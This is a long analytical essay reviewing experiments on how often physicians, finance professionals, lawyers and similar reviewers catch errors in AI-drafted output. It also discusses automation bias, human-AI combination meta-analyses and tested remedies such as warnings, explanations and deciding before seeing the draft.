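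In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Epocrates, a clinical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 physicians (65% to 75%) dealt inadequately with each error. At least a fifth of the physicians therefore edited a faulty draft without correcting the error. Because 55% to 65% edited the draft but only 25% to 35% corrected the error, a clinic that counted every edit as effective review would have overstated the catch rate by a factor of roughly two.

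Physicians caught the omission about as often as the false statements. Five of the 20 physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis, and between five and seven caught each of the other errors, including the typo. The sample is too small to rule out a real difference, since five catches out of 20 are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, an error prevalence of 22%. By the residual error formula, a catch rate of one third would lower that to about 15% if the physicians introduced no errors into the 14 sound drafts. Introducing errors into nearly one in ten of those would cancel the benefit. The study's main outcome was whether physicians dealt with the planted errors, which does not establish the false correction rate. A reduction of a third might be worth having for vaccination advice, but nobody could reasonably rely on it to protect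 a child with ketoacidosis.

The experiment also had no group of physicians who wrote replies without a draft. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without one, so the AI drafts may not have caused all the misses.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the physicians said the drafts were helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% agreed they reduced mental workload, and 70% considered them accurate. Fifteen of the 20 believed the drafts were safe to use, but at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a message with an error. A firm that surveys its reviewers will learn their opinion of the software, but not whether their review works.

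Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. They also mention burnout and the difficulty of thinking of another diagnosis after seeing a plausible one. These explanations are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. Every physician saw the same share of faulty drafts, so there was no comparison group with a higher or lower share.

### Flawed advice to trained doctors

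Training is an obvious remedy. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial among 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

In Lahore University of Management Sciences' trial *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case, and they also had the usual reference sources. Half of them had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's public record, these errors were subtle and clinically significant, but trained doctors should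 be able to identify them.

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participating doctor was in. According to the preregistration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings they listed for and against each one, for their final choice and for sensible next steps. A score of 85% therefore does not mean that 85% of the diagnoses were right.

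The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with partly flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with error-free advice chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). The university had planned for 25 doctors in each group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points, but ended up with 22. The effect was large enough that the shortfall made little difference.

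These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the doctors with flawed advice got the diagnosis right about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong. The errors would then have lowered accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points in those cases.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The 62% figure is therefore not necessarily the share of errors the doctors caught, because doctors who never opened a recommendation avoided being misled by it without detecting an error.

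The preprint attributes the gap to automation bias, which is probably partly right. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so the comparison mixes two effects. Flawed advice may have misled doctors who would otherwise have made the right diagnosis. It also deprived other doctors of correct advice that would have prevented their errors, and losing that help is not automation bias. The trial also had no untrained group, so although 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice, it may still have helped. A later trial with a similar design tested warnings to physicians.

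### When the model's own answer is wrong

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a model's real failures rather than planted errors, which are the experimenter's guess at how a model fails. At a hospital in Chengdu, 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from their admission records. They gave a first diagnosis unaided, a second after seeing ten candidate diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and a third after reading the model's reasoning. Yu and colleagues called the model's output biased if it failed to produce the correct diagnosis.

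The list of candidates helped the less experienced physicians. Before they saw it, doctors who had just finished residency and senior doctors from outside haematology did significantly worse than the haematologists. Afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly. The haematologists did not improve significantly.

Where the output was biased, most of these gains disappeared. The odds that a physician's second answer would be no better than the first were 46 times as high (95% confidence interval 6 to 5,868). The interval is very wide, and a large effect is unsurprising because improvement meant arriving at the correct diagnosis, which a list that omits the correct disease can hardly prompt. The measure also groups physicians whose answers stayed the same with those whose answers got worse, so it does not show how many abandoned a correct diagnosis.

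Other results from the same hospital are more useful for judging review. Reading the model's reasoning did not help the physicians when the model was wrong, which is discouraging for any firm that shows its handlers that reasoning in the hope that they will spot the flaw. The physicians rated biased output as less useful, but only after the researchers had revealed the true diagnosis, so we can't tell whether they were suspicious before then.

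Yu and colleagues also compared seven models with the diagnoses the admitting physicians had originally written for 158 patients. The physicians and the models tended to do badly on the same patients, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between the physicians' scores and the models' success at listing the right disease. Because of this overlap, it is wrong to multiply a model's error rate by a reviewer's to estimate how often both fail. But the overlap was far from complete. Sometimes a model found a disease the physician had overlooked, and sometimes the physician was right when the model was not. A reviewer can achieve more when the second kind of case is more common.

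### Loans, claims and court filings

The largest experiment with finance professionals planted discrimination instead of factual errors, and its AI did not generate text. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers work mainly at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which published a full report around the start of 2025.

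To create a pool of applicants, the researchers had 528 members of the public do sums against the clock and play a game in which each received a loan, invested it and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained random forests, a conventional kind of statistical model, to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from a generic model, a fair model or no model, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

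The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. The researchers had told them which kind of system they were using, and had warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Human oversight still did not prevent discrimination by the generic models. The fair models reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Professionals also sometimes overrode fair advice to suit their own discriminatory preferences, which is a false correction in the residual error formula.

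The Commission has described these results in two ways that seem hard to reconcile. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024) says that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were as likely to follow a biased system as an unbiased one, and concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. A conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues helps reconcile the two descriptions, reporting that overseers followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. They had only two applicants to choose from, so a person who never looked at the advice would agree with it about half the time. The advice may therefore have had little influence in either condition.

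If so, blind obedience was not the main problem. The professionals also had a financial reason to accept the bias. In banking, the generic model's predictions were right 91.7% of the time and the fair model's 84.5%, and a professional earned more by picking applicants who repaid more. A reviewer can therefore notice an error and leave it in because correcting it costs money. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

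Another recent experiment, in lending, concerned fraud by applicants rather than errors in AI output. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people with experience of underwriting or loan processing and gave each a package of more than 40 bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar records. AI agents had replaced the account holder's identity in every file, and nobody told the reviewers. In 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%), the reviewers raised a concern that pointed to a real alteration.

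All 14 problems that the reviewers correctly reported were mismatched numbers. They reported the mismatch in 9 of 23 judgements when two account numbers in the same file disagreed, and in 5 of 78 when the mismatch appeared only between files. They also complained that some pages looked edited, but the genuine originals looked the same.

The experiment had only three reviewers, many of their judgements concerned the same repeated numbers, and Ren and colleagues work for a company that develops fraud detection software. It also tested whether people can spot forged evidence, which is a different task from correcting an AI system's work. Still, the gap between 39% within a file and 6% across files suggests that reviewers might miss the error in the letter about the burst pipe, because the letter conflicts only with an endorsement in another document.

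Researchers in law have built suitable test material but have not yet tried it on lawyers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, then compiled 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with injected errors. They used the excerpts to test five AI models. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and found 84.4% of the errors (its recall). But its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 55.0%. If both figures describe the same set of flags, about six in ten flags were wrong. All the models struggled with subtler errors, and limited access to legal databases held back even the best. A lawyer with a subscription to one of those databases might do better, or might give up after fewer steps.

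A limited search found no experiment that planted errors in generative AI output and measured how many were caught by loan officers, claims handlers, compliance staff or lawyers. Such experiments may exist, particularly inside firms that do not publish their results. A catch rate that an insurer quotes for its claims handlers comes either from its own measurements or from studies in medicine.

### How the experiments differ from ordinary work

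All of these catch rates would need adjusting to describe ordinary work, because the experiments differ from it in several ways. Some of the differences probably make reviewers look better than they are, while others could make them look worse.

Planted errors are usually much more common than errors in ordinary work. More than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment by Biro and colleagues were faulty, as were half of the recommendations for Qazi's flawed-advice group. Errors were also too common in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Frequent errors may put reviewers on their guard. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed far more cancers when cancers were rare than when half the images contained one. If the same is true of reading text, physicians with an ordinary inbox would catch less than a third of the errors. However, frequent errors can only make reviewers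 more careful if they notice some of them. Every file in the loan experiment was a forgery, and the reviewers still cleared 87% of the files.

Experiments without real consequences could produce a catch rate that is too low or too high. Physicians who know that no patient exists may read less carefully, and the loan reviewers received a flat fee of $25 or $30 however many forgeries they found, so both groups may catch fewer errors than they would at work. But participants also know that researchers will check their answers, so they may take more care than a handler does on the two-hundredth letter of the day.

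*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, notes that most of the randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from written cases or structured tasks. Errors are easier to catch in a written case because the reader is given the relevant facts and doesn't have to search a long record for them between phone calls. But a doctor reading one also can't draw on what she knows about her own patients or ring one of them, which makes errors harder to catch. A claims handler has usually never met the customer, so she would lose little of that knowledge in an experiment, but she would be spared the search through the file, which is most of her job. Written cases would therefore probably overstate the catch rate by more in insurance than in medicine.

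Small samples make a catch rate imprecise but don't bias it up or down. Precision depends on the number of different errors as well as the number of people. The one-third figure comes from four drafts, and four other errors might have produced a quite different result even with the same physicians. Published catch rates may also be somewhat too low, because an experiment in which 20 physicians caught nearly everything would have attracted less attention and might never have been published.

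Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o and o1, but this matters less for planted errors than it would for a test of the model, because the experimenters decided which recommendations would be wrong. A better model mainly lowers the error prevalence. But the errors that remain are likely to be less obvious, and reviewers may trust the output more, so they could easily catch a smaller share of errors than the physicians did in Biro's experiment. Better software could raise the catch rate, for example by linking each refusal to the clause it relied on, although a link would not help if the model had overlooked the endorsement.

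## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Planting errors shows how many of them reviewers miss, but not whether the work would have been better without the reviewer or without the AI. To find that out, an experiment has to measure how well people and the AI each perform alone and how well they perform together.

Whether review helps can then depend on the baseline. Suppose that claims handlers get 10% of letters wrong when they write their own, that 5% of the model's drafts are wrong, and that 7% of letters are wrong after handlers review those drafts. That is three fewer wrong letters per hundred than handlers produce alone, but two more than the model produces alone. The software supplier can truthfully advertise the drop from 10% to 7%, but an underwriter who wants to know whether the review works as a control needs to compare the reviewed letters with the unreviewed drafts.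 The break-even condition, that handlers must correct more letters than they spoil, uses the same comparison.

The strictest baseline is whichever of the two performs better alone, here the model. Researchers call it "augmentation" when the person and the AI together outperform the person alone, and "synergy" when they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Without synergy, a firm that cares only about accuracy would do better to use just the more accurate of the two.

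A handler who approved every draft unread would have the same error rate as the model. If reviewed letters are wrong more often than unreviewed ones, the handlers must have edited drafts and introduced errors into more letters than they corrected.

### Fifty physicians and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial to measure people, AI and the two together. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Scorers who did not know which group each physician was in marked the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses.

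The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, prompted by the researchers, had a median of 92% and scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). The combination was therefore not detectably different from physicians alone but did worse than GPT-4 alone, so conclusions about its value depend on which comparison is used.

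Sánchez points out that the confidence interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial does not show that GPT-4 made no difference. The physicians also never saw the answers that scored 92%. They typed their own questions into a chatbot, whereas the researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds. The gap between 76% and 92% therefore combines the effect of the prompt with the effect of how the physicians used good answers. They may also have stuck to a first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but Sánchez notes that nobody tested any of these explanations.

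Goh and colleagues warn against treating the result as an argument for diagnosis without physicians. Clinicians had chosen and summarised the cases, so the model did not have to interview a patient or decide which facts mattered. Newer models have also long since replaced GPT-4. A later randomised trial of 92 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, found a modest improvement in patient care tasks even with GPT-4, according to the summary in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

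### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each paper had to report how people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Because the tasks varied widely, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A negative figure in the table means the combination did worse than the baseline.

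| Combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

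On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Results varied a lot between experiments, partly depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, participants used the same kind of interface to spot fake hotel reviews and to classify pictures of birds. With the hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. With the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but whether people or the AI did better alone was not randomly assigned, so the experiments in which people did better may have differed in other ways too.

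Results were better for creation tasks, in which people produced open-ended content, than for decision tasks, in which they chose from a fixed set of options. In a claims department, writing a letter is a creation task, but a handler who approves, amends or rejects a finished draft is doing something closer to a decision. The estimate for creation tasks also rests on only 34 results and is compatible with no effect.

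The search ended in June 2023, and most of the systems were conventional classifiers and predictors rather than language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with almost entirely different studies. As of 26 October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, so the second comparison, which matters most for review, has the least evidence.

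AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the update. The researchers checked small samples of this work with a second AI system, which agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the data from 30 papers. Larger independent checks would be reassuring, but the update's similarity to the earlier analysis, which was done by hand, makes a gross error less likely. A bigger problem is that the overall result doesn't measure accuracy alone. The update also includes measures of speed and creative quality, and a person working with an AI system will usually be slower than the system alone, so any speed results probably make the combination look worse than an error count would. Most of the experiments also let people use AI to do a task, rather than asking them to check a finished answer.

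### A dispute about learning

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object that the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reviewed all 74 papers and found that a typical participant did 30 trials in a single session, without practicing or finding out which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback on outcomes.

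In experiments that gave participants feedback, the average result for people and AI together, measured against the better of the two working alone, was 0.12, compared with −0.17 in experiments without feedback. The estimated difference was 0.34, with an interval (−0.01 to 0.69) that just includes zero. The gap was larger in experiments that also showed people the AI's explanations. There, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two without feedback (−0.31) and may have done better with it (0.30), though the second estimate is based on only 24 results. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment varied feedback at random, so the studies that offered it may have been easier or better designed in other respects.

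The experiments may well underestimate what people could achieve. But ordinary review, like the experiments, often lacks feedback. A handler who approves a wrongful refusal usually doesn't learn of the mistake, because the customer accepts the refusal or complains to another department. The experiments' discouraging average result may therefore be a fair guide to how review works at many firms now.

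### Newer trials with physicians

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing review, because its physicians saw the model's actual answers. Forty-two orthopaedic physicians in China diagnosed 40 written cases of rare disease, then diagnosed them again after seeing a model's first choice, five alternatives and a brief rationale. That model got 36 of the 40 cases right (90%), as did two of the three others tested. Senior physicians improved from 59% to 83%, and intermediate-level physicians from 42% to 69%.

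Senior and intermediate physicians both did much better with the model than without it, but both would have done better still by copying its first choice every time. Senior physicians ended with nearly seven wrong diagnoses on average. The model got four cases wrong, so at least 2.7 of these errors were in cases it got right, a false correction rate of at least 7%. For intermediate physicians, the rate was at least 24%. Some of these errors may have been diagnoses named too broadly, which scorers counted as wrong. Also, no group answered twice without the model, so part of the improvement could have come from seeing the same cases again on the same day.

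Copying the model's suggestions is the right strategy only if the physicians know in advance that it is right 90% of the time. The researchers told them that the suggestions might be incomplete or incorrect. This was true, but it may have led them to reject some good ones.

In the 2026 consultation trial, published in September, 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. These included the correct diagnosis in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). When only the physician's first diagnosis was counted, the difference was 9.2 points and could be due to chance.

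The trial also measured overreliance by running the assistant in the background of the unassisted consultations, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched the error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the physician could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points (−2.7 to 36.8) suggests that seeing the wrong answer sometimes led physicians to adopt it, but it could be due to chance.

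Most of the 57% appears to come from a tendency for physician and model to make the same mistake on the same patient, rather than from automation bias. The hidden suggestions made it possible to distinguish the two. The distinction matters for a firm choosing a remedy, because telling a reviewer to be more sceptical does little good if she would have made the same mistake unaided.

The assisted physicians were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the AI alone (odds ratio 1.24, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 3.44). The AI alone still depended on the physician, because it worked from a conversation that the physician was conducting. If the physician did not ask about a symptom, the AI might have no information about it.

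An exploratory analysis found that the assistant helped mainly on difficult cases. On the easiest quarter, physicians did about 8 points worse with it, perhaps because it distracted them from an obvious answer. But the researchers ranked difficulty by how well unassisted physicians in the same trial did. Some cases would have looked hard only because those physicians happened to do badly on them, and another group would probably have done better even without the assistant. The analysis therefore probably exaggerates the difference between easy and hard cases.

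The comparison group had no reference sources, unlike physicians in real practice or in the trial by Goh and colleagues. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations. The assistant used GPT-4o, which was already an old model when the paper was published.

### Legal work

Randomised trials in law have mostly used students and tested whether AI helps them, rather than whether they improve on the AI's work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster at realistic legal tasks but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

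A follow-up with newer tools had better results. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources and bases its answers on them. Both improved the quality of students' work, and both raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of six tasks.

The working version of the trial first circulated in 2025. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that the trial had 127 participants and that quality rose in four of the six tasks, mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Evidence that the tools improved accuracy was mixed, except for o1-preview on a task confined to one supplied document. Work that is better written but no more accurate may be harder to check.

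The researchers also counted hallucinations, such as invented cases, in the submitted work. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) quotes totals of three with Vincent AI, four with no AI and 11 with o1-preview. vLex, which sells Vincent AI, presents this as evidence that its product hallucinates less than people do, but the difference between three and four is too small to support that claim. The gap between four and 11 is also weak evidence, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight if the groups were the same size and the hallucinations independent.

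All 11 hallucinations were in work that students had handed in, so they are the ones that remained after whatever checking the students did. Nobody reported how many hallucinations the tools had originally produced, and the trial had no group of unedited AI answers, so it cannot show what share the students' checking removed. The tools' suppliers gave free access but no money, according to Schwarcz and colleagues. Two law firms and the two universities' law schools paid for the research.

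Another trial by Schwarcz and colleagues at Minnesota bears on whether AI erodes the skill needed for checking. About 100 students took part, according to Midwest Frontier AI, a blog. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview with Schwarcz, reports that students who used AI early in the process did better later, even after losing access to it. This is more encouraging than the fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists, but students preparing one piece of work are a poor guide to handlers who have not written a letter for three years.

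### Whether review loses value as models improve

As a model makes fewer errors, its reviewers have fewer to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. The pooled experiments are consistent with this argument. People and AI together did better than the stronger of the two when people were better than the AI, and worse when the AI was better. With each new model, the AI overtakes people on some more tasks. The orthopaedic physicians lowered the accuracy of a model that was right 90% of the time. The argument is probably right where reviewers see only what the model saw and all errors are about equally serious, at least for reviewers who are free to override the model.

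Many reviewers, however, know things that the model does not. The claims handler may have spoken to the customer that morning and learned that the pipe burst overnight, which rules out gradual damage. If that call is not in the file, the model cannot include it in the draft, however well it reasons. Experiments with written cases cannot measure this advantage, because they give the reviewer and the model the same information. The advantage shrinks if the insurer gives the model call transcripts, so it depends more on the firm's records than on the quality of the model. The insurer might therefore ask the handler for the missing fact instead of asking her to approve the whole letter. In the 2026 pooled analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that is only a correlation.

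Average accuracy is also the wrong measure when a few errors do far more harm than the rest. In Department B, the hypothetical claims team with the better model, reviewers corrected 25 wrong letters a year and introduced errors into 99 correct ones. Suppose an ordinary wrong letter costs £500 to put right, but one of the 25 would have led to a loss of £100,000. Review would then save about £62,500 a year, before subtracting the reviewers' pay, even though it raised the error rate. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where it may be worth keeping people who are less accurate on average if they prevent rare disasters.

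The claim that reviewers catch severe errors needs its own evidence, because severity does not make an error easier to notice and people often miss rare errors. In the experiment with drafted replies to patients, only five of 20 physicians caught the child's ketoacidosis. A firm that justifies human review as protection against catastrophic errors should test its reviewers on such errors.

Some firms would keep a person even if the person did not improve accuracy, because the law may require human involvement or customers may reasonably want someone who can hear an objection and change the decision. Such firms cannot use the AI alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the person alone is then a suitable baseline. But accountability does not always require someone to read every letter, and a handler who signs 200 a day without time to open the policy can be blamed for errors but can prevent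 few of them. If an insurer keeps reviewers for accountability, any letters they make worse are a disadvantage of doing so.

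## Trials of ways to make review work better

A remedy can raise the share of errors caught just by making reviewers doubt everything. Claims handlers who distrust every draft will find more of the wrong refusals, but they will also rewrite more correct letters. Department B's handlers were already spoiling about four correct letters for every error they caught. Trials of remedies therefore need to report what happened when the AI was right as well as when it was wrong, but few do.

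### Warnings and confidence signals

A general warning that AI makes mistakes is easy to give, but there is little evidence that it works. In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, banking and human resources professionals followed discriminatory advice as often as fair advice, even though the researchers had warned them about it. A warning about one particular output could help more, because the reviewer would know where to spend her time.

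*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of warning together. Seventy-two physicians, all with some training in language models, worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light.

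According to Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, the light's colour depended on how Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models gave a rating of 100%.

Physicians given the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to the abstract of *Mitigating Automation Bias*. The score covers the quality of a physician's reasoning as well as the diagnosis, so it doesn't measure the share of AI errors caught. In the team's earlier trial, flawed advice lowered a similar score by 14 points, so a 7.6-point gain seems worthwhile.

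The abstract gives a single difference, without separate figures for sound and flawed advice. If it is an average over all six cases, physicians might have gained 15 points on the flawed cases and lost nothing on the sound ones. They might also have gained 20 points on the flawed cases and lost 5 on the sound ones, because an orange light made them doubt good advice. If the model were wrong 5% of the time instead of half the time, the first pattern would raise the average score by less than a point, while the second would lower it by more than three points.

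The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two cues, because the same physicians saw both. The traffic light seems more likely to have caused any selective improvement, since the accuracy figure was the same for every case.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let reviewers follow a model's reasoning and notice its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared explanation formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

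| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy against no AI (95% confidence interval) | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Followed a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% | 90.1% |
| List of five | 65% for the first choice | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% | 87.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% | 90.8% |

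The last two columns cover cases in which the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong or both right.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, and it did much better than the list. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, so the reasoning did not detectably help them catch more errors. Part of its advantage in overall accuracy may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on one more case when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across formats, though this also removed the cases where the format mattered most.

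The radiologists also followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses that came with faulty step-by-step reasoning. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and ignored the reasoning, which was harmless here. But the result suggests that a reviewer may approve a letter without checking its argument.

The poor result for the list is more useful to anyone designing a review screen. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so physicians stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. A claims system that offered three possible grounds for refusal might similarly lead a handler to overlook that the claim should be paid. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so asking them would not have revealed the list's weakness. GPT-4 working without a radiologist outperformed every group.

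### Deciding first

For a claims handler, the equivalent of an independent double check is to decide the claim from the file before opening the draft.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions unaided and then again with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0 to 78.4), so they abandoned a correct answer they had already committed to in about a third of these cases. All of them answered unaided first, so the study does not show whether more would have been misled if they had seen the model's answer at the start.

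A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions, reports that physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but that the trial did not show either to be better than the AI alone.

Deciding first may make people resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little if physicians saw them afterwards.

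If the handler decides first, she should probably not tell the model her decision. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) simulated consultations on 61 cases with GPT-5 and two other models, and found that clinician input steered the models toward both kinds of recommendation. If a handler types "this looks like gradual damage, please check", the model may just repeat her opinion in more polished wording.

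### More time, and what people do with it

Some reviewers plainly need more time. But extra time helps only if they use it to look for evidence against the draft.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers unusually good conditions for reviewing AI answers. Each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was to be right, then saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

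GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers who were given only its answer were right on 74% after their research. Ten others, who did the research without AI, averaged 73%. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People may have trusted the whole answer a little more each time they confirmed any part of it. If a letter contains nine true statements and one false one, a handler who checks a few at random will mostly find true statements, and may become more inclined to approve the letter.

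The freelancers were mostly working outside their expertise, whereas claims handlers know their policies. No group had only five minutes, so the study does not isolate the effect of time. Later recruits were told they could take longer than 20 minutes, and they earned $15 for most correct answers. Few took longer, and the later recruits were right about as often as the earlier ones.

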